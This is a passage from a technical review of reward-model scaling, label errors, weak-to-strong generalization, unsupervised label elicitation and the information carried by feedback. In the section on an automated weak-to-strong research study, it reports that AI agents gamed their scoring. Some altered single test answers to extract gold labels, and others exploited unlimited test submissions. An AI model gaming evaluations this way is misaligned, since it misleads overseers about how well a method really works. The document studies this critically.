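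More persuasive evidence comes from using the models to pick the best of 256 answers. The largest model's choices peaked after only 600,000 training pairs on Alpaca Eval, but kept improving until 10 million on Arena Hard. Both benchmarks use an AI judge, but the judge's instructions on Arena Hard are to value concise answers, while on Alpaca Eval they are only to pick the best answer from a human perspective. The same model thus levelled off at very different points depending on the judge's instructions.

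Errors in the forum votes are a less likely cause. When Wang and colleagues used two strong reward models to remove votes that conflicted with the models' scores, accuracy rose by about two points on correct answers and by at most 0.6 points on Chatbot Arena votes.

The judges may also want different things. If 60% of judges prefer brief answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, a reward model that gives each answer the same score for everyone can predict at most 60% of choices between the two, whatever its size. A model that also takes the judge's identity as input could predict them all.

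Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, give each user a personal score of this kind. It is a weighted sum of a few shared scores, for qualities such as formality or brevity:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j}\lambda_i^{\,j}\,\phi^{\,j}(x,y)$$

All users share the functions $\phi^j$, and only the weights $\lambda_i^j$ are specific to user $i$, so a handful of choices is enough to estimate the weights. With fewer than ten choices from a new user, the method predicted that user's preferences 10–15% better than a single shared score did. In a trial with 28 volunteers, the method used 15 choices from each to produce answers that they preferred to GPT-4o's standard answers 67% of the time.

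With personal scores, larger reward models and more data both helped, even though the task was purely a matter of taste. The advantage of larger models shrank as the data grew, the reverse of the pattern for GPQA, perhaps because predicting taste takes less knowledge than recognising a correct answer. This makes disagreement between judges a good candidate explanation for at least part of the plateau. But the scaling experiment used language models to simulate users, and these are probably more consistent than real people. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not test the forum-trained models.

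### The square-root-logarithmic law

In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* returned to the gold-model design with newer and larger models. A gold model of 70 billion weights labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 questions people had asked chatbots. Reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights learned from 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each reward model then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The paper reports the highest average gold score each reward model reached at any number of answers.

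With $M$ comparisons, that peak gain closely follows

$$\text{gain}\approx a+b\sqrt{\log M}$$

The form comes from a simple picture in which answers have normally distributed quality and the comparisons help to pick the best. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the distance above the mean grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The full law also has a term for how far the policy may move from its starting point. It implies that a developer should let this distance grow only as fast as the labels can support.

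Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55. If the law continued to hold, a second gain of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. If the gain instead grew with $\log M$, it would take 150 million. The experiment only partly distinguishes the two forms. For the smallest model with clean labels, the square-root form explains 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm 99.0%, and the difference is not significant in the paper's own test. The evidence for the square root is stronger for the two larger models with clean labels. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fits far worse throughout.

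This law has no separate term for model size. Size can change $a$ and $b$, but the gain from further labels shrinks in the same way at all three sizes. The results give no evidence that a larger reward model would escape diminishing returns from labels, although the sizes span less than a factor of seven.

Label noise did not change the form either. The paper repeated the runs for the two smaller models with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The square-root form still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, though the plain logarithm fitted very slightly better for the smallest model. The paper suggests that when labels are noisy, the pattern becomes clear only with a larger dataset. But this noise is the mildest kind of error judges could make, because it is independent from label to label and falls mostly on pairs of similar quality.

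The interpretation of the law also depends on how $M$ grew. Every question came with 300 comparisons, so $M$ grew by adding questions, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The gain may come as much from the variety of questions as from the number of labels, and a developer who collected more labels on the same questions might gain less.

### When the plateau belongs to the test

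Errors in the test labels can also produce a plateau. Suppose the labels in a test are right with probability $p$, their errors are independent of the model's, and the model's true accuracy is $a$. The model agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured accuracy}=ap+(1-a)(1-p)$$

If 73% of the labels are correct ($p = 0.73$), a perfect model scores 73% against them, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 68%. Raising true accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the measured score by less than five points. Someone who saw scores rise slowly towards 70% as models grew might conclude that size had stopped helping, even though the models had become nearly perfect.

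Published figures often give the rate at which judges agree with one another, which differs from the rate at which each judge is right. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If two judges are each right with probability $q$ and err independently, they agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. At 73% agreement, each judge would be right about 84% of the time, so a perfect model would agree with either judge about 84% of the time.

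Stiennon and colleagues report that, on news articles, their model with 6.7 billion weights matched people's choices 66.5% of the time, almost the 66.9% at which people matched each other. If errors are independent, these figures imply that each judge was right about 79% of the time and the model about 78%. The model had roughly caught up with one judge, but a better model could still have matched people's choices up to 79% of the time on the same test. The smaller model's 62.4% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 71%, so increasing the model's size improved true accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 4 points on the test.

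Loss can mislead even more than accuracy. Against labels that are right 73% of the time, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 73% has an average loss of 0.58. A model that is always 99% sure of the correct answer has a loss of 1.25, worse than the 0.69 for pure guessing. Growing confidence in correct answers could explain why loss rose on some of the subjective tests in *WorldPM*. It cannot be the only explanation, because the plateau remained when Wang and colleagues corrected for overconfidence. They did this in their check on style, by rescaling the models' scores to fit each test.

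Some test labels are wrong. In one Chatbot Arena example, the question is whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. It need not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The voter chose an answer that claimed to prove the statement, while the reward model preferred the one with the counterexample. Hand-picked examples like this cannot show how common such errors are.

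A cheap check is to have more people label the test set. If each judge is right 73% of the time and they err independently, the majority of five is right about 87% of the time, and the model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 80% instead of 68%. A jump like that would show that errors in the test labels caused the old plateau. The check fails when judges share a mistake, and the scores become even harder to interpret. If 27% of the labels are wrong, all because judges prefer long answers, a model that has learned this preference scores 100%, while a model that is always correct scores 73%.

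### What a gold model leaves out

The gold-model experiments avoid noisy test labels because the gold model's scores are the truth by definition, but this also means the labels cannot be systematically wrong. If the gold model preferred the answer that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a reward model that learned the same preference would be scored as correct. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, since real judges may choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

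The design therefore provides good evidence about model capacity but none about the supervision signal. The labels in Gao and colleagues' main experiment contained no errors by the gold model's standard, and a larger reward model still did better with the same number of them, so the reward model's size was a limit there. It is harder to say how quickly size would stop being a limit with human judges. People are probably harder to imitate than a gold model, which gives the same verdict every time, bases it only on the text, and in that experiment shared the GPT-3 architecture of the models that learned from it.

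The forum votes come from people, but the models trained on them differ in more than size. A model with 72 billion weights has usually retained more from pretraining than one with 7 billion. The larger model may do better on MMLU-Pro because it had already learned more of the answers in pretraining and needed the labels only to learn to prefer correct answers. The limit would still be in the model, but more pretraining data might have helped the smaller model as much as more weights.

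Growth also reduced one bias in these experiments. The larger the model and the more votes it had trained on, the less its choices depended on length. But Wang and colleagues found that the models' choices followed length more closely than the voters' own choices did, so growth was reducing an exaggeration that the models had added. This result doesn't show whether growth would also remove a bias that the voters really have, such as a taste for flattery.

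## What happens when the labels improve and the model stays the same

A researcher can measure how much error flawed labels cause by training the same model twice, once on the flawed labels and once on correct ones. This is difficult with human judges, because the tasks people judge badly tend to be those for which nobody has the correct labels. Most experiments therefore use weak-to-strong training on questions whose answers the researchers already know.

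### Measuring what the labels cost

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR). It compares three scores on the same test: the weak supervisor's score, the student's score after training on the supervisor's labels, and the student's score after training on gold labels, called the strong ceiling.

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

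If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. Gold labels would raise the student's score to the ceiling without any change to the model, so the 10-point shortfall is due to the supervisor's labels. The student would still get 20% wrong with gold labels, and those errors must come from the model, the training method, a shortage of labels or mistakes in the test.

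Because PGR is a ratio, a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42.

PGR also starts from the supervisor's score and ignores what the student could do before further training. In *Trust Functions*, a model with 1 billion weights averaged 43.1% on five sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. A model with 13 billion weights scored 73.8% with no further training, 74.7% after training on the small model's labels, and 81.2% after training on correct ones. These scores give the trained student a PGR of 0.83, but the untrained student would already have had a PGR of 0.81. The weak labels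 produced 12% of the improvement that correct labels did, and *Trust Functions* reports this share in place of PGR.

### The first weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models of the same general design as GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers paired supervisors and students of many sizes on 22 language tasks, on finding the best move in chess puzzles, and on the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

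Weak labels hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others. On the language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with the weakest supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF, so this result is often read as a warning about human feedback, but the warning is indirect. The gold labels for this task were people's choices between answers, so the experiment measured how much is lost when a small model imitates human judges. As in the experiments with a gold reward model, any errors in those choices counted as correct.

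The poor result was also partly due to the training method. Burns and colleagues first trained the students to predict the text of the conversations, without showing them which answers people had preferred. This raised PGR on reward modelling by 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. The students came closer to their ceiling with labels that were no better than before, so the performance lost to weak labels depends on how the student is trained.

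The largest improvement on the language tasks came from a change of this kind, called the confidence loss. It trains the student partly towards the supervisor's label and partly towards the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no:

$$L=\mathrm{CE}\big(f,\;(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f\,\big)$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the student gives to "yes", $f_w$ is the supervisor's probability, $\hat f$ is the student's rounded answer, and CE (cross-entropy) is the penalty for differing from the target, which is its second argument. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.4. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the highest value Burns and colleagues used, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student becomes slightly more confident in "yes", even though the supervisor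 leans towards "no".

With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students. It also used a fact about the data that the supervisor had not provided. The researchers had balanced each dataset so that half the answers were "yes", and they set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's answers were also "yes". This threshold had little effect in most cases but a significant effect in a few.

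In another experiment, they trained the student on weak labels, froze it, and then trained only a new final layer on gold labels. Average accuracy on a subset of the language tasks was 78%, compared with 82% for a student trained entirely on gold labels and 72% for a final layer trained on gold labels without any earlier fine-tuning. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal state, although the student's own answers were less than 78% accurate.

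Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may be too favourable. Pretraining text contains people's answers to questions much like those in the tests, but it would contain no answers at the level of a future model that surpasses people. A model pretrained on human writing may also copy human errors much more easily than it copies a small model's errors. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but this may not hold with human supervisors.

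### A better supervisor for the same student

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the same student, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, on labels from two supervisors, GPT-2 and a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. The table shows the results of ordinary training on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and common-sense questions (CosmosQA).

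| Test | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 0.18 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 0.21 |

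Better labels raised the student's accuracy by 9 to 15 points on all three tests. PGR hardly changed on two of them, because the supervisor had improved along with the student.

With GPT-2's labels, the student got 22.1% of the science questions wrong. Gold labels would have removed 15.5 points of that, so about 70% of the errors came from the labels. The share was also about 70% on BoolQ and 63% on CosmosQA. With the better supervisor, it fell to a little under half on all three. As labels improve, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from something else, so any estimate of the labels' share applies only to labels of the quality used to measure it.

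In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) kept an image-classification student fixed and varied how long they trained the final layer of its supervisor, AlexNet. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker. They then replaced the single supervisor with a set of specialists, each covering some of the image categories. The student's latest guess decided which specialist labelled an image, and the method discarded labels inconsistent with the student's predictions. This beat the single supervisor by more than 15%. The specialists were also small models, so dividing the work among them improved the supervision without requiring a supervisor as capable as the student.

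### Choosing which labels to trust

A developer can also improve a set of labels by using only some of them. Lang and colleagues replaced the supervisor's label with the student's own answer whenever a classifier predicted that the student was likely to be right. They trained the classifier on the student's answers to a separate set of science questions with known answers. For the remaining questions, they adjusted the supervisor's labels slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

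With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, PGR rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on SciQ, from 0.18 to 0.41 on BoolQ and from 0.21 to 0.45 on CosmosQA. These gains were larger than those from the confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own answers on every example. When GPT-2 supervised the same student, the confidence loss helped on SciQ but lowered PGR on BoolQ from 0.04 to −0.11, which means the student did worse than its supervisor. Making a student more confident in its own answers probably helps only if those answers are already good.

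The classifier used to decide when to trust the student did not work in every subject. A classifier trained on science questions was no better than chance at predicting which school mathematics problems the student could solve.

*Trust Functions* applies the same idea to the supervisor. When the supervisor writes an answer, a small network takes the supervisor's internal state at the last token and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained this network on one labelled dataset, applied it to other datasets in the same format, and kept only the labels it rated highest. On the multiple-choice questions, the student with 13 billion weights reached 80.9% with the filtered labels and 81.2% with correct ones. Across eight pairs of models on these questions, the filtered labels did about as well as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

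The chess experiments show the filter's contribution in more detail. The supervisor, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, found the best move in only 6.9% of the test puzzles. The table shows the accuracy of a student with 14 billion weights after training on either puzzles the filter chose or the same number of other puzzles.

| Puzzles used for training | Supervisor's labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|
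| Without the filter | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by the filter | 44.1% | 43.6% |

Correcting the labels on the unfiltered puzzles added less than 2 points, while choosing different puzzles and keeping the supervisor's labels added 6. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but that did not explain the gain for this student, which reached only 35.9% when trained on puzzles of matching difficulty picked without the filter.

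For the filtered puzzles, gold labels even produced a slightly worse student than the supervisor's labels did. The two sets of labels differed on about 5% of the moves, and in those cases a chess engine often rated the supervisor's move as stronger than the official answer. The "ceiling" is also not a strict upper limit, because the student trained on filtered labels beat the one trained on gold labels for unfiltered puzzles, with a PGR of 1.13.

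Before training on the labels, the student had scored zero under the rules of this test. It had probably learned a good deal of chess in pretraining, and the labels probably taught it mostly to answer in the form the test required. It seems unlikely that such a weak supervisor taught it to play chess that well.

### Doing without human labels

If the ability is already in the model, it may need no outside labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels its own training examples and then learns from them. The method searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score on

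$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D)$$

The first term, $P(D)$, measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. The method hides one label at a time, shows the model the remaining examples with their labels, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. The second term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

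The first term alone could be satisfied by labeling every claim in the set "true", since each label would then be perfectly predictable from the rest. The second term prevents this with a rule that two conflicting answers cannot both be true.

Nobody could try every possible set of labels, so the method builds one up step by step.

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of those already there.
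3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

The method can also return to an example and relabel it, so it can recover from a bad start. Labelling an example took between two and four steps on average.

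Wen and colleagues compared these labels with others by fine-tuning the same Llama 3 model on each set within a task. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks.

| Task | Labels for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With the model's own labels (ICM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? (GSM8K) | Gold | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
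| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | Gold | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | One person's choice for each pair | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Gold | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On the three tasks with gold labels, the model did about as well with its own labels as with the gold ones. On Alpaca, where the test was to predict the majority choice of four people, it did better with its own labels than with people's. Human judgement failed most clearly on the blog posts, where five annotators guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time. A model prompted with human labels fell well short of the 80% it could otherwise reach.

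Wen and colleagues initially thought these results were too good to be true. They repeated the runs on files with all the labels removed, and one team member reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. They cannot rule out that the pretraining text contained some of the test material, but the Llama models often did no better than chance on these tasks without further training.

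The same model did better on Alpaca and the blog posts once the researchers replaced the human labels, so part of the shortfall came from errors in the supervision signal. But the replacement labels came from the model, so it could already make these judgements. The experiment shows that poor labels can stop a model from using an ability it already has. It does not show how to improve a model on questions that pretraining has not equipped it to answer, and it does not rule out that good human labels would have worked equally well.

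The distribution of label errors matters as well as their number. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some gold labels until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the model's own labels. When they put each set in a prompt as examples, the model did substantially better with its own. Burns and colleagues had found nearly the opposite when training a student model on a supervisor's labels. Random errors did little harm, but with equally accurate labels from a supervisor whose mistakes were easy to copy, the student hardly improved on the supervisor. The amount of data may explain the difference. Burns and colleagues trained on 13,000 labels, enough for random errors to average out, whereas a prompt holds at most a few hundred examples.

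### Where the model's own labels fall short

To find where the method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked a Llama model which of two poems was better and used ICM to produce the labels. The result was no better than guessing. The model had learned some standards for what makes a poem good, but pretraining could not have included this judge's taste, so the model could learn it only from a label or a sentence of explanation.

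The same limit affects more realistic tasks. Labels that marked every popular myth as true would also be fairly coherent, since they would reflect what many people believe, so coherence alone cannot ensure that labels track the truth. The labels did track the truth on TruthfulQA, presumably because the model associates the word "true" more strongly with accuracy than with popularity.

Wen and colleagues also applied a faster version of ICM to Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. They used 5,000 pairs of answers to train two reward models, one on ICM's labels and one on human labels as good as those Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant. A reward model based on a larger Claude model gave the two assistants about the same average score. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics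 and programming.

In a direct test of the two reward models, the one trained on human labels did better on average. On two difficult sets of questions, one about chat and one about mathematics, most of the reward models in the study were close to chance, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time. The human labels evidently supplied something there that ICM could not draw out of the model. But when Wen and colleagues used only 512 human labels, ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs did 6% better.

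The version without human labels still relied on people, who wrote the instruction to prefer the answer that is "more helpful, harmless, and honest" and chose the consistency rule. One such sentence can give a lot of information to a model that already understands the words. The comparison is therefore between thousands of individual judgements and a short description of what people want, and for chat the description was enough.

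### An automated search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. The supervisor was a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings and code, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

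One of the agents' more successful methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows how such a gain is possible. It asks the untrained student, in several different wordings, which reply is better, and uses the answers as a prior. It also estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of examples, then combines the two using Bayes's rule.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor, which is right 60% of the time on examples like this, picks B. The odds for A are 0.7/0.3 × 0.4/0.6, or about 1.56, which makes A 61% likely to be better. The method therefore favors A, despite the supervisor's label. If the supervisor were right 80% of the time on such examples, A would be only 37% likely to be better, and the method would keep the supervisor's label. The student trains on these corrected labels, and the method then repeats the process using the trained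 student's estimates.

The 0.97 is harder to interpret. The agents had no access to the gold labels, but they could submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this turned the test set into "a validation set", meaning data used to choose between methods. Some agents also changed the answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the score went up. Others tried many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next.

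Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, describes several ways the agents gamed the setup and states that the researchers detected and disqualified those entries. But choosing the method with the best score also uses the gold labels, even if nobody extracts one. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor. If a method is right 70% of the time, luck alone typically moves its measured accuracy by about 1.4 points. If an agent tried 100 equally good methods and their luck were independent, the highest score would be about 3.6 points too high on average, which would add 0.36 to that method's PGR. Related methods tend to be lucky on the same questions, so the real effect would be smaller.

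Burns and colleagues measured a mild case of this by using gold labels only to decide when to stop training. PGR rose by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling. On the language tasks, it was 10 points higher than when they used the weak labels to decide when to stop. They called this use of gold labels cheating and did not count it as a valid method.

The unlimited scoring was therefore a source of supervision, because choosing a method by its score gave the student information about the target beyond what the weak labels provided. People supervising a model more capable than they are would have no such score. The 0.97 is good evidence that the student could make these judgements, but weaker evidence that the supervisor's labels were enough to elicit them.

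The best check on the agents' methods is whether they work on other tasks. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics, so it cannot have depended entirely on luck with the chat questions. On programming it reached 0.47, about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second method the researchers tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming, where the student's untrained judgements, which the method relied on, were much weaker. The researchers let themselves adjust the settings for each new task, but not the methods. They had kept mathematics and programming out of the agents' main search because the agents found shortcuts in that data, such as assuming that the most common answer to a problem was correct.

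The researchers then tested the agents' Bayes's rule method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own preference data. Anthropic calls this method the agents' most effective, while the full study calls it one of the best. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked for those preferences badly, because they had the model answer with a single letter and did not let it reason first. If so, the model may well have had the ability, but neither the weak labels nor the method brought it out.

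## How much information feedback carries and how much a model must store

A model can learn very little from correct labels if each one carries little information. It could also fail to learn from informative labels because it has too few trainable weights to store that information. Researchers can estimate both the information in the labels and the storage capacity of the weights in bits, and recent experiments suggest that having too few trainable weights is rarely the problem in reinforcement learning.

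### What different kinds of feedback carry

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, and a rating on a five-point scale at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Nixon (2026) gives both figures in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* and expects human noise to reduce them. Written feedback carries more, and the amount depends on how hard each token is for the model to predict. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts typical training text at about one bit per token. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates about three bits per token for a model well into pretraining. The table applies this range of one to three bits per token to feedback of different lengths.

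| Feedback on one question | Bits received |
|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | At most 1 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | At most 2.3 |
| Written correction of 20 tokens | Roughly 20 to 60 |
| Full demonstration of 300 tokens | Roughly 300 to 900 |

Most of the information in a demonstration may be irrelevant to what the developer wants the model to learn. Suppose a doctor writes 300 tokens explaining that cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis. If the developer only wants the model to learn whether the claim is true, one bit is enough. The rest concerns the doctor's wording, examples and order of points. Some of that may serve another purpose, such as teaching a reassuring tone, but nothing in the text marks which parts matter. If the doctor is right about such questions only 80% of the time, the verdict carries 0.28 bits however long the explanation is, unless it contains evidence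 the model can use to check the verdict.

Early work on human feedback used very little information. The 5,000 comparisons in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* could carry at most 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes, which is about the size of a hundred words of plain text. If each comparison carried only 0.16 bits, as in the earlier example, the total would be 800 bits.

### At most one bit per attempt

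Thinking Machines Lab derives a similar limit for training with automatic rewards. It applies to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, when the model receives a single reward at the end of each attempt. The attempt then changes the weights by

$$G=S\cdot A$$

where $S$ is the direction that would make the attempt more probable. The advantage, $A$, is a number that sets how far to move and whether to go forwards or backwards. The training program computes $S$ from the model's own text, so $S$ contains nothing new about which answers earn a reward. Only $A$ does. If $R$ is the unknown reward function, the data-processing inequality gives

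$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\;\le\;H(A)$$

where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the advantage, or how unpredictable it is. A number that can take $B$ distinguishable values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 B$, so a right-or-wrong mark supplies at most one bit. The size of the model makes no difference.

Most attempts supply less than one bit of information. As Ord points out, a mark carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because the developer could have guessed most of the results in advance. If it succeeds once in 1,000, the average is 0.01 bits.

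The limit does not apply to all reinforcement learning. An agent that also learned to predict what it would observe after each action could take in much more information from the same attempt. Thinking Machines Lab says the one-bit figure may hold only for policy gradients.

### How small an adapter can be

If training supplies so few bits, a small adapter should have room for all of them. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

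$$W'=W+\gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scale, and $B$ and $A$ are now the matrices of trainable weights. Their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million weights. Earlier research found that networks can store about two bits per weight, so the adapter could store almost 20 times as much information as training could supply.

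Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight, to within the noise in the results. The same was true in a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B and harder problems, including on competition questions held out from training. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The best rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full training, so using one rate for both would have made the adapters look worse than they were.

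Supervised training gave a different result. When the models learned to imitate large sets of written answers, low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and smaller adapters fell behind sooner. Their error kept falling, but more slowly. A shortage of trainable weights may therefore show up as slower learning rather than a plateau.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* introduces TinyLoRA, which finds the main directions in which each weight matrix already acts and learns to adjust them with a handful of numbers that many layers can share. After reinforcement learning with 13 trained weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and with 120 it scored 95%. The paper gives the model's score before this training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain from 13 weights was either about 15 points or less than 4.

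The results on six mathematics benchmarks are a better guide, because GSM8K left little room for improvement. The table shows average scores after training on a harder set of problems.

| Model | Before training | About 200 weights trained | About 100,000 weights trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
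| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

About 200 weights produced 80% and 87% of the full improvement in the two general models, but only 29% in the model specialised for mathematics. So the title's figure of 13 weights does not generalise, even within one family of models. The scores in the first and last columns come from another project, and differences in setup may account for a point or two.

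Thirteen trained weights at 16 bits each come to 208 bits. Training on GSM8K used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the marks could carry up to 90,000 bits at one bit per mark. Most of that information was redundant or unnecessary for the final score, since 208 bits were enough to turn the original model into the improved one. The 208 bits do not include the billions of frozen weights that the model used to do the arithmetic.

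Supervised training with 13 weights reached only 83%, and with 120 only 84%. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* attributes the gap with reinforcement learning to how well each method separates useful information from the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem several times. Features that help it succeed consistently appear with high rewards, while incidental wording appears with both high and low rewards, so its effects cancel out. A single demonstration offers no such contrast, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. This explanation is plausible, but the model wrote its own answers in reinforcement learning, while someone else wrote the demonstrations. The paper acknowledges that supervised training might behave differently on the model's own answers.

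### What an adapter remembers

These arguments assume that an adapter can store about two bits per weight, a figure measured on whole models. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this capacity for adapters. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence contained exactly 704 bits. General knowledge doesn't help predict random tokens, so a trained model that could encode a sequence in 300 bits must have memorised the other 404.

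On a small language model, a rank-1 adapter stored 2.4 bits per weight and a rank-16 adapter stored 3.4, compared with about 4 when every weight was trainable. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen models stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per weight. These are lower bounds, since storage was still rising when training ended. The assumption of two bits per weight was therefore sound or slightly conservative.

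The amount an adapter stored depended on where it was placed as well as how many weights it had. With about 37,000 weights in each, adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored about 50% more than adapters on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Thinking Machines Lab had found a similar difference in ordinary supervised training, where an adapter on the attention layers alone did worse than one of about the same size on the feed-forward layers.

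Tan and colleagues then compared what the same adapter stores under supervised training and under GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 2,000 sums of three-digit numbers, and accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% with either method. They measured how much each adapter had memorised about those sums by taking the number of bits it saved in encoding their answers and subtracting the number it saved in encoding 2,000 unseen answers.

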